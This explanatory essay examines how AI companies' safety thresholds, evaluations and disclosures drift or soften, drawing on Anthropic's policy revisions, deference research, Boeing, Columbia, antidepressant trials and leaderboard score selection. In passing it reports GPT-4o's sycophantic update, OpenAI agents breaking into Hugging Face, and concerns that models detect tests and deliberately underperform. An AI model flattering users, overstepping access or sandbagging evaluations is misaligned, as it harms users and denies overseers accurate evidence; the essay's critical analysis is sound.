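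Anthropic has continued to rely on judgement. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's next report still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, because models had become too capable for its best task-based tests. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) adds that Claude was by then writing a large majority of the code that went into Anthropic's products. The company believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not twice as fast.

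Anthropic warned that comparing each new model with the last can have a "frog-boiling effect", in which gradual changes hide the crossing of an important threshold. On a set of questions about creative biology, three successive models scored 0.49, 0.52 and 0.60. The scores rose only modestly from one model to the next, but all three were far above the 0.14 that biologists with doctorates had scored on a subset of the questions. Anthropic declined to treat the test as strong evidence of safety.

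### Revised safety frameworks

Companies also revise the frameworks that define their thresholds. Anthropic revised its policy twice in 2025 and five times between February and July 2026. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before developing models that needed the level below, arguing that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups. In May 2025, the same month it activated the safeguards for one safety level, it excluded sophisticated insiders, such as employees able to steal a model, from the threats that level's security standard had to cover. It reasoned that misuse by the public was a more likely route to harm than theft by the few employees capable of it.

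The largest change came on 24 February 2026, less than three weeks after the release of Opus 4.6. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer promises to meet those recommendations alone.

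Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons: the thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected, governments had been slow to act, and some of the stricter safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. It also argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. The company still promises to delay in some circumstances, for example if it has a clear lead in developing highly capable models. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post written in a personal capacity, points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise its commitments, although readers could easily have thought them binding.

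The current threshold for automated research is also much higher than the one in the Opus 4.6 survey. It requires either a model able to replace Anthropic's whole research staff or a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) narrowed the doubling condition in July. If AI tools kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed to half its usual pace, they would have doubled the pace of research, but the model would not have crossed the threshold. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should detect self-reinforcing, accelerating progress, which a steady pace does not show.

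Other companies have made similar changes. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework that lets it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to acknowledge any such change publicly and to make it only if the overall risk of severe harm would not meaningfully increase. It also removed persuasion as a category with its own thresholds and said it would address persuasion through its usage rules. Google DeepMind did the opposite that September, adding a threshold for harmful manipulation.

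Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, which the reviewers called "moving the goalposts". The institute has a stake in this finding because it campaigns for strong action on AI risk, but Anthropic's own account confirms that Anthropic made such a change.

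### Telling revision from drift

Revising a rule does not necessarily make it worse. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days late, and it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six (Anthropic, 2026). The longer interval gave testers time for slower and more thorough work, although the change also looks like a company excusing its own breach.

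To separate justified revision from drift, it helps to ask whether the company made the change before it knew the result the change would affect, and whether its revisions ever make a release harder. The table applies both questions to changes at Anthropic.

| Change | Timing | Effect on releases |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower security standard (May 2025) | Same month as the safeguards took effect | Easier |
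| Sabotage reports for models beyond Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Before the release of Opus 4.6 | Harder |
| Stricter definition of a worrying virology result (by February 2026) | After results from earlier models | Easier |
| End of the general commitment to pause (February 2026) | Before Anthropic judged that a model had crossed the next thresholds, but with models close to them | Easier |
| Anthropic's trustees can request an outside review (April 2026) | Not tied to a particular result | Harder |
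| Narrower test of accelerating research (July 2026) | While AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research | Easier |

The virology change shows why the timing matters. Anthropic had asked experts to write instructions, with a model's help, for reconstructing a virus, and counted the critical failures out of a possible 18. It originally treated an average below 4.5 as an important warning. Experts averaged 8.4 failures with Opus 4 and 5.6 with Opus 4.5. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered the threshold to 1.8, saying this better reflected the difficulty of carrying out the instructions in a real laboratory. Experts using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6, which is above both thresholds. But Anthropic made the change after Opus 4.5 had come within about one failure of the old threshold, and experts using a future model could now average below 4.5 without triggering a warning.

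Neither question is conclusive on its own. A company can often see a result coming, so a change made before the final test may still be a response to the expected result. Early frameworks also contained cautious guesses, and companies will sometimes legitimately learn that a rule was too strict. A long series of changes that all made releases easier would be stronger evidence of drift than any single change, but Anthropic's record is mixed.

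Comparing each new rule only with the previous one can hide how far a standard has moved. NASA's engineers compared damaged rings with earlier damaged rings, although the original design allowed no damage. Anthropic publishes its old policies and its reasons for changing them, so readers can compare its current policies with the original ones. It ended its commitment to pause suddenly and publicly, so critics noticed at once. Its move from automated tests to staff surveys was easier to miss because it happened over several system cards.

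## How deference keeps doubts unsaid

Standards drift more easily when the people who notice a problem don't mention it. Deference means giving way to the view of a superior, a client or a group despite reading the evidence differently. An evaluator may change her mind because she decides her manager is probably right, or she may keep her opinion and say nothing. Her report looks the same either way, but only in the second case could she later tell an investigator that she had disagreed with it.

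Changing one's mind to agree with others is often sensible, because superiors tend to have more experience and colleagues may have noticed something one has missed. But it makes agreement less informative. When five testers all say a model is safe, their manager can't tell whether they reached that conclusion separately or four of them followed the fifth, in which case she has only one independent opinion.

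### Students who saw the danger

*Experiences of pressure to conform in postgraduate medical education* describes two simulations in which trainees followed other people's mistakes. In one, most trainees put a needle into the wrong part of a knee after seeing needle holes there. In the other, most medical and nursing students reported incorrect vital signs after hearing people secretly working for the researchers report the same values. The results don't show whether the students had come to believe the wrong values or just didn't want to contradict anyone.

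*A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students* (2021) describes a Canadian experiment in which Violato, Witschen and colleagues asked 59 student paramedics and respiratory therapists to assist a senior doctor, played by an actor, who kept failing to insert a breathing tube into a mannequin while its oxygen level fell. All 59 realised the patient was in danger, but 21 never directly challenged the doctor.

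The 21 students who did not challenge the doctor still spoke. On average they offered four suggestions or questions and read the oxygen level aloud five times, slightly more than the students who did challenge him. One told him that a level of 74%, which is dangerously low, was "a little low". The doctor dismissed such remarks. All 21 heard him say that he was ultimately responsible for what happened, and some then backed away from the bed. But 28 of the 38 who challenged him had heard this too, so it did not stop most of those who heard it from challenging him.

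The students had practised speaking up for patients' safety about three weeks earlier. A randomly chosen half had also written about the harm that obedience can do, which made no measurable difference. The simulations typically lasted about a minute and a half, and some of the silent students might have objected with more time. Still, the experiment shows that people can see a danger, mention it repeatedly and never say that someone should stop. An evaluator who has asked her manager whether a score "might be a bit high" may later sincerely remember raising the problem.

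### A theory of yes-men

According to Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993), ordinary performance pay can produce deference without anyone ordering it. A manager who can't watch a worker investigate something may judge his effort by comparing his finding with her own. This is a reasonable check, because a worker who had done nothing would often get a different answer. But it also rewards the worker for guessing what the manager found.

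A simplified version of the model shows how this changes a report. Let w be the worker's measurement of some quantity and m the manager's. The worker also has an impression of the manager's finding, h, picked up from remarks and past opinions. Suppose that w and m differ from the truth by independent, normally distributed errors of the same typical size, that h differs from m by another such error, and that the worker knows nothing else about the answer. If the company pays the worker more the closer the report r comes to m, the best report is the worker's best guess at m:

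r = ⅓w + ⅔h.

A worker who only wanted to be accurate would also give the manager's view some weight, because it is evidence about the truth, but less:

r = ⅔w + ⅓h.

If the worker's own measurement suggests that 12% of a batch of parts are defective, and the worker thinks the manager found 6%, the accurate report is 10% but the best-paid report is 8%, even though nobody has asked for a lower figure. If the worker had no idea what the manager had found, their best guess at the manager's figure would be their own measurement, and an honest report would pay best.

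The manager cannot simply correct for this, even if she knows both formulas, because she doesn't know how badly the worker misjudged her finding. If she tries to recover the worker's original measurement from the best-paid report, the result's error has five times the variance it would have had if the worker had told her w. A manager who doesn't suspect anything is worse off, because she will treat a partial copy of her own opinion as independent confirmation.

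Prendergast concluded that a firm may do better to avoid incentive pay so that its workers stay honest, and that the urge to conform tends to centralise decisions. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, replied that an optimally designed contract can secure both effort and honesty. This is a good answer to the claim that the two must conflict, but it is less helpful in a workplace where promotion depends on a manager's general impression, which no contract specifies.

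The worker in the model deliberately slants the report, so the theory best describes people who hide what they think. But the same incentives could produce sincere agreement. A company that promotes people whose findings match their managers' will gradually fill its senior posts with people who honestly share the managers' views, much as factories that choose their own auditors end up with lenient ones.

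### Nurses and a doctor on the telephone

The best-known study of deference at work is a 1966 experiment by the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes how a researcher calling himself Dr Smith telephoned 22 nurses on night duty and told them to give a patient 20 mg of a drug called Astroten, twice the maximum daily dose on its label. The nurses had never met Dr Smith, the drug was not on the ward's approved list, and hospital rules forbade medication orders by telephone. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the form when he arrived. Twenty-one of the nurses prepared to give the drug, which was a harmless placebo, before an observer stopped them.

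The researchers also described the situation to 33 nurses and student nurses at another hospital, and 31 said they would refuse. The comparison is rough because these were different people, most of them students, and nobody was waiting on the telephone. Still, it suggests that professionals' confidence in their own independence does not reliably predict what they will do.

Dr Smith gave an order, so the study is not strictly an example of organisational pressure. The interviews are more relevant because they show why the nurses saw no reason to object. About half of the 21 who complied said they had not noticed the dose was too high, and the rest had assumed that a dose ordered by a doctor must be safe. If they were telling the truth, few of them were hiding a doubt, because they had either let the doctor's judgement replace their own or not checked the dose. The nurses also said that doctors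 often gave orders by telephone and became annoyed when nurses refused.

A later attempt found much less obedience. In 1977 Rank and Jacobson telephoned 18 nurses, posing as a doctor the nurses knew, and asked them to give an overdose of Valium, a familiar drug. The nurses were free to consult colleagues, and only two prepared to give it. The researchers changed the doctor, the drug and the access to colleagues all at once, so we can't say which mattered most. In a 2020 simulation by Delaloye and colleagues, 24 of 48 children's resuscitation teams followed a senior doctor's incorrect drug order. Obedience therefore seems to depend heavily on the situation.

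Some separate evidence suggests that colleagues matter. In the 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram had an experimenter tell volunteers to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 versions of the experiment and found that 43.6% of the 740 participants continued to the maximum voltage. Group pressure to disobey was one of eight factors that affected how many participants disobeyed. An evaluator who can discuss a doubtful result with other experts may be in a similar position to the nurses who could ask a colleague.

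### Unspoken rules about speaking up

Employees can stay silent even when nobody has threatened them. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, interviewed staff at a large corporation and found that they withheld even suggestions that would have helped the company. The staff seemed to follow rules about speaking up that they took for granted. In three further studies, the researchers checked how common such rules were and developed questionnaires to measure them. The answers helped predict who stayed silent, even after accounting for other known causes.

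*Implicit voice theories* (2011) lists five beliefs that discourage people from speaking up at work. People assume that the boss will take criticism of a practice personally, and that they need solid data or a solution before they raise a problem. They also believe that they should not go over the boss's head or embarrass the boss, and that speaking up will damage their careers.

Most of these rules concern good manners as much as danger. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes Detert and Edmondson as writing that people sometimes experience their reluctance to speak up as "a sense of inappropriateness" rather than fear. An employee who feels this way could truthfully tell an investigator that nobody had intimidated her.

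An approachable manager may not be enough to change this. Knoll, Neves and colleagues, in *A multi-level approach to direct and indirect relationships between organizational voice climate*, surveyed 696 employees in 129 teams at 67 organisations. They found that members of the same team or organisation tended to share these beliefs. Even after accounting for how open managers seemed to be, they found that the shared beliefs helped explain why people stayed silent. People can often describe such beliefs when asked, but don't notice how the beliefs affect what they do. The researchers could not follow the beliefs over time, so the survey doesn't show whether they cause silence or develop in workplaces that are already silent.

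For evaluators, the belief that one needs solid data to speak up may be the most harmful of the five. Early signs of a problem are usually ambiguous, and waiting for proof can mean waiting until after the decision, as the engineers found in the teleconference before the Challenger launch. People also seldom apply the same standard to a vague feeling that everything is fine.

### Boeing's delegated inspectors

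The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking. At Boeing, these employees decide whether designs and parts meet the FAA's rules, but Boeing pays them and controls their careers. In October 2018 and March 2019, two of the company's new 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down.

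In 2016, while Boeing was still seeking certification for the MAX, it surveyed its employees who acted for the FAA. Of those who replied, 39% perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% were concerned about what would happen to them if they reported it. The figures became public through an investigation by the House transport committee. The committee's majority staff reported in September 2020 that some of these employees had raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensors and repeated activation of MCAS. Their colleagues dismissed the concerns or failed to investigate them properly, and the employees did not pass them on to the FAA.

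These employees raised their concerns with the company that employed them but not with the regulator they represented, as someone who believes in not going over the boss's head would. The survey does not prove that pressure kept them from telling the regulator, since it recorded perceptions and did not link them to particular approvals. The committee's staff also knew which of many engineering worries had turned out to matter, and nobody could have known that at the time.

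Deference does not explain everything that went wrong with the MAX. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, although a jury later acquitted the only one prosecutors charged. That admission concerns alleged fraud and tells us little about the employees in the survey.

Later official findings suggest that the pressure was not confined to the MAX. In August 2020 the FAA proposed fines of about $1.25 million, alleging that Boeing managers in South Carolina had pressured or interfered with employees acting for the agency. Boeing then reorganised the management of these employees. In February 2024 an expert panel, set up under a law Congress passed after the crashes, reported that the new structure left fewer opportunities for interference but still allowed retaliation, particularly over pay and who would be laid off first in a downturn.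 As in Prendergast's model, a manager who influences an inspector's pay can sway the inspector's judgement without asking for anything.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Evaluators who do speak up may have little effect, especially if they have only an impression to set against a series of good scores. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

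OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. The company had changed the model's training in several ways, including adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change looked beneficial on its own, but together they seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

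Before launch, OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to the model in what it informally called "vibe checks". Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its pre-launch tests measured it. It therefore had to choose between favourable figures and a few people's unease. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later described this as "the wrong call".

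The testers' warning counted for less because they had broken the unspoken rule about having solid data. Interconnects AI, a newsletter on AI research, estimates that a company checks hundreds of signals before a release, and notes that it is hard to work out what is wrong with an odd model. "Relying on qualitative judgments feels risky", it adds. A manager could use the good scores to justify a launch, but would have to argue against them to delay it because a colleague had a bad feeling.

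The company's procedures also gave these doubts little weight. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI had used its tests for deception and hallucination (confidently stating falsehoods) more to track progress than to stop a release. So even a tester who correctly identified the problem would have had no formal threshold to cite.

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* interprets the episode as a sign that OpenAI released the update prematurely, though that is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI has not said how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless. If testers feel uneasy before most launches, ignoring them this time may have been a reasonable decision with a bad result, but if they rarely do, the company overlooked a strong warning. The account also doesn't show whether any testers kept doubts to themselves. But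 OpenAI published an unflattering explanation within days and promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the metrics looked good.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety and alignment researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI and the researchers agree on little about the reasons for the dismissals.

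OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In the same statement, printed in The Indian Express (2026), it also referred to a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described in public. OpenAI denied that the decision had anything to do with raising safety concerns and said it had never dismissed anyone for doing so. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, it told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem was not limited to their work with an outside group.

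The researchers dispute this. Balesni said OpenAI told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Korbak said the only reason he heard was the way he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. He said he got no details and nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Wang said OpenAI dismissed her over access to an executive's email. She said she had once needed that access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

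Three dismissed OpenAI safety researchers wrote in an open letter that the company's communications about the dismissals had made their former colleagues "afraid to speak". According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they said they had acted within the working norms of the time and had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. They asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators, preserve its ability to monitor its models and support open discussion with outside researchers. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with these recommendations and was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

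OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Employers often have legal and ethical reasons not to discuss why they dismissed someone, as thezvi acknowledges in a commentary otherwise sympathetic to the researchers. Sharing confidential information without permission can also be serious misconduct, whatever the motive. But a company that wanted to punish critics could give the same explanation and the same reasons for withholding the details.

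OpenAI apparently used to tolerate open criticism. Before his dismissal, Korbak wrote publicly that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. The letter also describes a workplace where staff could disagree openly until that week. This history makes OpenAI's denial somewhat more plausible, but it would also make a sudden change more noticeable to those who stayed.

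The dismissals' effect on colleagues depends less on the true reason for them than on what colleagues believe it was. An employee who sees only a one-in-five chance that the three lost their jobs for talking to outsiders may still decide not to mention a marginal doubt to METR. Any such effect would mostly suppress bad news, since few people worry about losing their jobs for passing on good news. It would also affect external evaluators, who depend on staff to tell them which records exist.

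However, nobody has shown that any OpenAI evaluation has changed because of the dismissals. There are no public figures on how many concerns staff raised before and after them. Current employees could be silent because they are afraid, because they agree with the company or because of ordinary confidentiality. The three researchers and OpenAI each have an interest in a version of events that favours them. The publicity may even protect some of the remaining safety staff, because dismissing another critic would now attract immediate attention.

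Some employees may also have remembered earlier departures. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked staff who left to sign agreements not to disparage the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped these terms after they became public. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left that spring, gave up his shares so that he could criticise the company. He later described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about the risks of advanced AI, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI*. Another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, lost his job in 2024 over an alleged leak. He says this was a pretext and that he was really fired for taking security concerns to the board.

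The three researchers also asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, so that nobody would have to guess "where the shifting lines now are". Clear rules would help even if OpenAI was right to dismiss the researchers. Staff who don't know which conversations are allowed will probably avoid some that are, including some in which an evaluator would have learned of a problem.

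## How findings soften before they are published

An evaluator who puts a doubt in writing often has no say in what later readers see. Her notes go into a team report, someone condenses the report for managers, and someone else writes the public version. Each writer has to leave out most of the material. A finding softens when the details they drop are mostly the ones that made it look worse or less certain.

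### From the tester's notes to the announcement

The table follows an invented test result through five documents. The company requires extra safeguards for any model that scores 60% or more.

| Document | Text | What the writer left out |
|---|---|---|
| Tester's notes | Five runs. Two crashed while the model was doing well. The others scored 43%, 52% and 61%. Experts scored 45%. The model often gave up early, so better software might raise its score. | |
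| Team report | Three valid runs averaged 52% (range 43% to 61%). Experts scored 45%. We excluded two runs for technical reasons. | How the crashed runs were going, and the early giving up |
| Summary for managers | The model scored 52%, somewhat above experts and below the threshold. | The range and the excluded runs |
| System card | The model scored 52%, below our threshold of 60%. | The comparison with experts |
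| Launch announcement | The model is below our threshold for this danger. | The score |

Every sentence in the table is true, but the announcement leaves out everything in the notes that would make a reader suspect the model belonged above the line.

Shortening a document is legitimate, and few readers of an announcement want a crash log. The opposite-stake test helps distinguish editing from softening. Suppose the three runs had averaged 62% and one had scored 53%. If the same writers would then have mentioned the low run and the crashes and asked for more tests, they were softening the result.

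A company may have good security reasons to withhold the name of a pathogen or the details of a working attack, but it can usually still publish the score, the number of runs and the uncertainty. It can also mark where it has removed something. An unmarked redaction looks the same as softening, so when METR mentioned only the redactions it considered highly relevant, readers had to rely on its judgement.

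### Antidepressant trials

To measure softening, researchers need the original findings as well as the published ones. The FDA has the originals for drug trials, because companies must tell it in advance which trials they will use to seek approval and how they will analyse them. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's records of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with the journal articles about them.

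The FDA considered 38 of the 74 trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. It considered the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were never published, 11 were published as if they had been positive, and three were published as negative or questionable. A doctor who read every article would therefore have seen positive results in 94% of the published trials, while the FDA considered only 51% of all the trials positive.

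The 11 converted trials show how a failed trial can be reported as a success without falsifying any numbers. Each article highlighted a favourable result on something other than the main measure the company had named beforehand. Nine of the articles omitted the main result, and two gave it less prominence. Together, the missing and converted trials made the drugs look 32% more effective than they did in the FDA's data. Turner and colleagues could not determine whether companies and authors had failed to submit the missing trials or whether journals had rejected them.

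Wording can soften a result even when the article reports it correctly. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* follows 105 antidepressant trials, including the original 74. The FDA had judged 52 of them negative or questionable. Journals published 25 of these 52, ten as positive. Of the remaining 15, five had abstracts that concluded the treatment worked. Someone who read only abstracts would have recognised at most ten of the 52 as failures.

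Reporting has since improved. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) examined four newer drugs and found that journals had reported seven of the 15 negative trials accurately. It attributes much of the improvement to policy changes such as compulsory trial registration. But it also found two failed trials that had appeared only in a combined analysis, which produced a significant result by handling patients who dropped out differently. The separate, non-significant results began on the fifth page of the results section.

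These studies compare documents, so they can't show what anyone intended. Some authors may have knowingly hidden a failure, while others may have believed the favourable measure was more meaningful.

### The Columbia briefings

A doubt can weaken within a single morning. On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia lifted off, a piece of insulating foam struck its left wing. Engineers from NASA and its contractors spent the following week trying to work out how badly the foam had damaged the shuttle. Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven people on board. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report, published that August, described what had happened to the engineers' assessment.

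The engineers had used a program that predicted how deeply debris would cut into the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. It predicted serious damage, but they expected it to overestimate. In the title of a slide they presented on 24 January, they wrote that test data indicated "conservatism", meaning that the real damage should be less than predicted. At the bottom of the slide, they gave the foam's estimated volume as 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times the 3 cubic inches in the test that supported the title. The board, drawing on an analysis by the information designer Edward Tufte, wrote that a senior manager could easily read the slide without realising that lives were at stake.

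A manager who had heard the presentation then summarised it aloud for the team in charge of the mission. He said the analysis was unfinished and there was a lot of uncertainty about the debris, but the engineers did not expect heat to burn through the wing. He did not mention how far the foam lay outside the range of the tests. Restating his summary, the chair said there was no safety problem for this flight, though some repairs might be needed before the next one. The board concluded that, in condensing the presentation, the manager had left out the assumptions and uncertainties that signalled danger.

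The engineers began the softening themselves by putting the reassurance in the title and the reason to doubt it at the bottom. Managers were also ready to be reassured, because foam had hit the shuttle on earlier flights and they had come to regard it as a maintenance problem. A more careful summary might not have changed their decision, since they had already turned down requests for images of the wing, but it would have forced them to decide knowing how little they could learn from the tests.

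### The best of many scores

In AI, the clearest case of selective disclosure concerns Chatbot Arena (now Arena), a leaderboard on which users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that companies could test several unreleased variants of a model there and make only the best one public. Meta tested 27 variants on the main leaderboard shortly before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, so they had a stake in the criticism.

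As with rating shopping, the best of several honest scores overstates the truth. Suppose a company tests N equally good variants, and each score contains an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of σ. The best score will on average exceed the true ability by

- 0.56σ for 2 variants
- 1.54σ for 10 variants
- 2.0σ for 27 variants.

If random error in the scores has a standard deviation (σ) of 10 points and all 27 variants are equally good, the best score will be about 20 points above the variants' true ability. If their true abilities also have a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score will be about 28 points above the average ability, with 14 points from ability and 14 from luck.

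Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between the two scores. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlapped and the gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, but it does not answer the objection, because a company that publishes only its best score benefits from this noise.

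The operators have a stronger argument about the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports simulated gains of about 100 points from ten variants and about 50 points from 20, which are hard to reconcile. LMArena objected that the simulation's spread was arbitrary, and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. By the calculation above, this implies a σ of about 5 points. The margins of error on the model that Singh's team entered twice imply about 10. Luck alone therefore probably adds 10 to 20 points for a company that tests dozens of variants, so 100 looks far too high.

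LMArena also argued that private testing helps companies find their best model, and that fresh votes soon correct scores that were high by luck. Both points have merit, though the best model on Arena is the one its voters like most. Meta's Llama 4 entry was a version customised to appeal to people, and LMArena said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made this clearer.

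In their reply, the operators promised that if a company had tested more than ten variants at once, they would mark the model's score as provisional until it had received 2,000 fresh votes. The policy of April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, is broader but vaguer, treating every pre-release score as preliminary until there are "enough" fresh votes, however many variants the company tested. Arena also now keeps a public list of retired models. However, the current version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets companies test multiple variants, receive the results privately and withdraw an unreleased model partway through testing. It does not require anyone to publish the losing variants' scores, which was the first reform Singh's team requested.

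According to Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, Arena also sells detailed evaluations to AI developers and other businesses, and this service reached $100 million in annualised revenue eight months after its launch. Stricter disclosure rules would now apply to companies that pay Arena, though the payments do not show that it favours them.

Full disclosure would not remove all of the luck, because readers who look only at the top of a leaderboard are also selecting the best of many scores. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, analysed published scores for 173 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. They estimated that the 79.2% score shared by the top two models was about 0.9 percentage points too high. Seven of the 13 rises in the top score during 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points.

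The simple calculation can also exaggerate, because variants of one model tend to fail on the same questions and so their errors on a fixed benchmark are not independent. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) finds that, in the scenarios it considers, 27 related variants need the same statistical correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboards ask companies how many candidates they tested.

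If a company tested several nearly finished versions of a model for a dangerous ability and reported only the lowest score, it would understate the danger in the same way.

### Whether system cards support their conclusions

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (AI Lab Watch, 2025), the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman examined the reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic publish on their models' dangerous abilities. His main complaint was that the companies didn't explain how their scores led to their conclusions. OpenAI's o3, for example, matched or clearly beat human experts on three of four biology tests. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with biological threats, but did not explain why o3 was still below that point or what score would have changed its conclusion.

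Some of his examples involve lost details like those in the invented table. Anthropic reported, without giving a score, that Claude Opus 4 had "generally higher performance" than an earlier model on three simulated networks. The earlier model had already broken into two of the three. Anthropic had also warned, when discussing an earlier model, that one biology test was no longer hard enough to rule out danger. It did not repeat the warning when it reported results on Claude 4.

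Stein-Perlman also argued that companies underestimate their models by testing them badly. One model scored 0.21 on part of an AI research benchmark when Anthropic tested it, but had scored 0.51 when METR tested it. Anthropic said the scores were not directly comparable, but did not explain why. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research, and later about 0.72 when it counted several attempts instead of one.

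He describes his examples of poor testing as cherry-picked, so they don't show how common the problem is. A badly explained conclusion may also be correct, and he accepts that the companies may have had good reasons they did not publish. Security could be one of them for biological tests. But a company can keep its questions secret and still state which score would have worried it.

Two other assessments describe similar gaps. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports omitted the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares recent reports with a reporting standard called STREAM and recommends more openness where reporting is still limited.

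The record for 2026 is mixed. In its system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave the score it considered notable on two virology tasks and admitted doubt about the weapons threshold, which partly answers Stein-Perlman's complaint. Yet METR found the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report inadequate for the report's conclusion. Redwood Research has since argued that system cards and risk reports present alignment tests as more reliable than they are. In its view, tests of whether a model can act unnoticed seem weak, because models probably recognise that they are being tested, may not show everything they can do, and could deliberately underperform. It adds that METR's own Frontier Risk Report also treats current alignment tests as broadly reliable, though with more uncertainty. If Redwood is right, explaining the scores better will not be enough, because the scores themselves will be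 weaker evidence than they seem.

### OpenAI's economic research

A company can also soften the public record by not publishing a study. In December 2025, WIRED's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about research on the harm AI might do to the economy. Its four anonymous sources said this had contributed to the departure of at least two members of the economic research team. One of them, Tom Cunningham, left in September and wrote in a farewell message that the team faced a tension between rigorous analysis and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company.

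OpenAI replied that it had hired a chief economist and widened the team's work to cover AI's uses, benefits and effects on society. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Scrutiny Over Economic Research as Departures Highlight Publishing Limits*, the company also said its economists still published rigorous analysis. After Cunningham left, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon wrote in a memo that the company should build solutions as well as identify problems.

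Both accounts may be accurate. A team can publish sound work on more subjects while its unfavourable findings take longer to be published or never appear, so the wider scope does not refute the allegation. Kwon's position is reasonable for a company that sells AI, and it forbids nothing. But an economist who read the memo could easily conclude that a paper on job losses would be more welcome if it also proposed a remedy, and might choose a different subject next time.

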